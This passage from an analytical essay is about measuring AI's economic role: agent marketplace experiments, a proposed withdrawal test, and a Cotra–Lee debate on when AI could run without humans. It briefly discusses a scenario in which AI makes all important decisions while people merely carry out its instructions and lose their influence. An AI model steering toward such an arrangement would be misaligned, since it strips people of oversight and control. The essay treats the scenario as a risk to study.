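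Neither a count of purchases nor a survey of customer satisfaction would have shown this advantage. Detecting it requires running the same trades with different agents, as Anthropic did. The participants all worked for one company and all the agents were Claude, so advantages in an open market could be larger or smaller.

### Would the work continue without people?

Economic data describe what AI does while people are available to help. Wilmers and colleagues found that interactive agents spend most of their session time waiting for someone to respond, but the logs don't record what the agents would do if nobody did. Some might stop, and others might guess and carry on. A long record of reliable work isn't evidence that a system can manage without help either. A Drexel University professor, whose view Inc. Russia summarises, warns that an AI system can work well for months, until employees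 get used to checks that rarely change anything, but they still have to step in when it fails.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, proposes a milestone for complete independence, which is a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. If a plague killed everyone, these systems would keep the power stations running, mine the quartz for new chips, and build and repair the robots that do this work.

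In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that AI will stop needing humans within ten years. Timothy B. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots mainly lack good enough AI to control them, and software can improve quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also a serious obstacle, because they lack dexterous hands and need frequent repairs. He also expects robots to do 99% of many jobs while a person does the last 1%, so a mine in Chile would still need someone on site. Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, other people might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such knowledge because automating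 the work is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

Cotra considers full self-sufficiency a late milestone and suggests weaker ones, based on how many people a given population of AI systems needs and whether those people need any expertise. Lee can imagine a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, but could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. Those people would have lost their influence even though the AI still needed them, so slow failure doesn't require AI to be self-sufficient. They could still refuse to work, and Lee hopes they would.

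The share of tasks that AI does is a poor measure of this kind of dependence. Suppose the wholesaler sends out 100 orders a day, which takes 2,000 tasks, and AI and other machines do 1,900 of them. The business is 95% automated, but the effect of sending the staff home depends on which 100 tasks they do.

| What people do each day | Orders sent on day 1 without them | Orders sent on day 30 without them |
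|---|---|---|
| Put a customs label on each of the 100 parcels | 0 | 0 |
| Handle five unusual orders from start to finish | 95 | 95 |
| Do 100 small maintenance jobs | 90 on average | 4 on average |

In the last row, a system without maintenance has an assumed 10% chance each morning of stopping for good, so the chance that it is still running on day 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A one-day trial would hardly distinguish this business from the one that could keep sending 95 orders a day.

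A withdrawal test could tell them apart by removing human help in steps and recording how long output lasts after each one:

1. People stop answering questions and approving actions.
2. They stop correcting mistakes and restarting systems.
3. They stop doing the remaining physical work.
4. Suppliers, repairers and power companies withdraw their staff too.

A firm could try the first three steps itself, but the fourth would need a simulation. The agents in Anthropic's 2025 marketplace managed the first step. *Project Deal* reports that no human intervened once trading began. The agents would have failed at the third step, because employees had to meet in person to exchange the goods.

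The test should also record why the work stopped, to distinguish a system that can't fill in a customs form from one that fills it in correctly but legally needs a person's signature. Few firms would want to lose real orders to a test, so they might run it on artificial ones, which would probably involve fewer unexpected problems.

Even a clear failure may not last. If the wholesaler buys a machine that labels parcels, the first business in the table goes from needing people for all 100 orders to needing them for none, while its automated share rises by only five percentage points.

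### Work without a price or a label

People also use AI agents for errands that involve no sale. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* describes an agent that found a wrong project number in an email its user had written about a permit, and drafted a correction. Another, Meta's Muse, found that an airline credit was about to expire and, when asked, requested an extension from the airline. The main trace of such requests in economic data might be the airline's higher costs from handling them.

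Project Swap measured a case of such unpaid work. Nobody paid for the books, so the trades would have added nothing to GDP. The agents still had a measurable error rate, ranking 39% of pairs differently from their owners. Outside an experiment, statisticians could use time-use surveys to ask people what an agent did for them, how long the work would have taken them, and whether they had to correct it.

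Government decisions have no market price either. Michigan's budget could have shown what its fraud-detection software cost, but not that most of the automated findings were wrong. Armed forces have reasons to keep their use of AI secret, as do criminals, whose reasons are stronger. Cultural influence is also hard to see, because a story or song written by AI can reach millions of people without anyone buying it. When a company adds AI to a word processor at no extra charge, its customers may not know they are using it.

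For text, researchers can estimate AI's share with a classifier, much as Daniotti and colleagues did for computer code, but the result depends on the classifier's errors. If *s* is the true share of documents written by AI, the share that the classifier flags is

flagged share = *s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

where *d* is the share of AI-written documents that it detects and *f* is the share of human-written ones that it flags by mistake. Suppose it flags 15% of an agency's letters, with *d* = 80% and *f* = 5%. The true share is then about 13%. If *f* is 10% instead, the true share is only 7%. Formal official prose might well raise *f*, so researchers should test the classifier on letters that the agency wrote before language models existed.

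Even someone who knew exactly what share of an agency's letters AI wrote would need the agency's internal records to find out who made the decisions in them.

Surveys and classifiers will reveal little about the use of AI in crime or secret military work. We are likely to learn about these uses from leaks, investigations and failures, which over-represent systems that made mistakes or whose users got caught.
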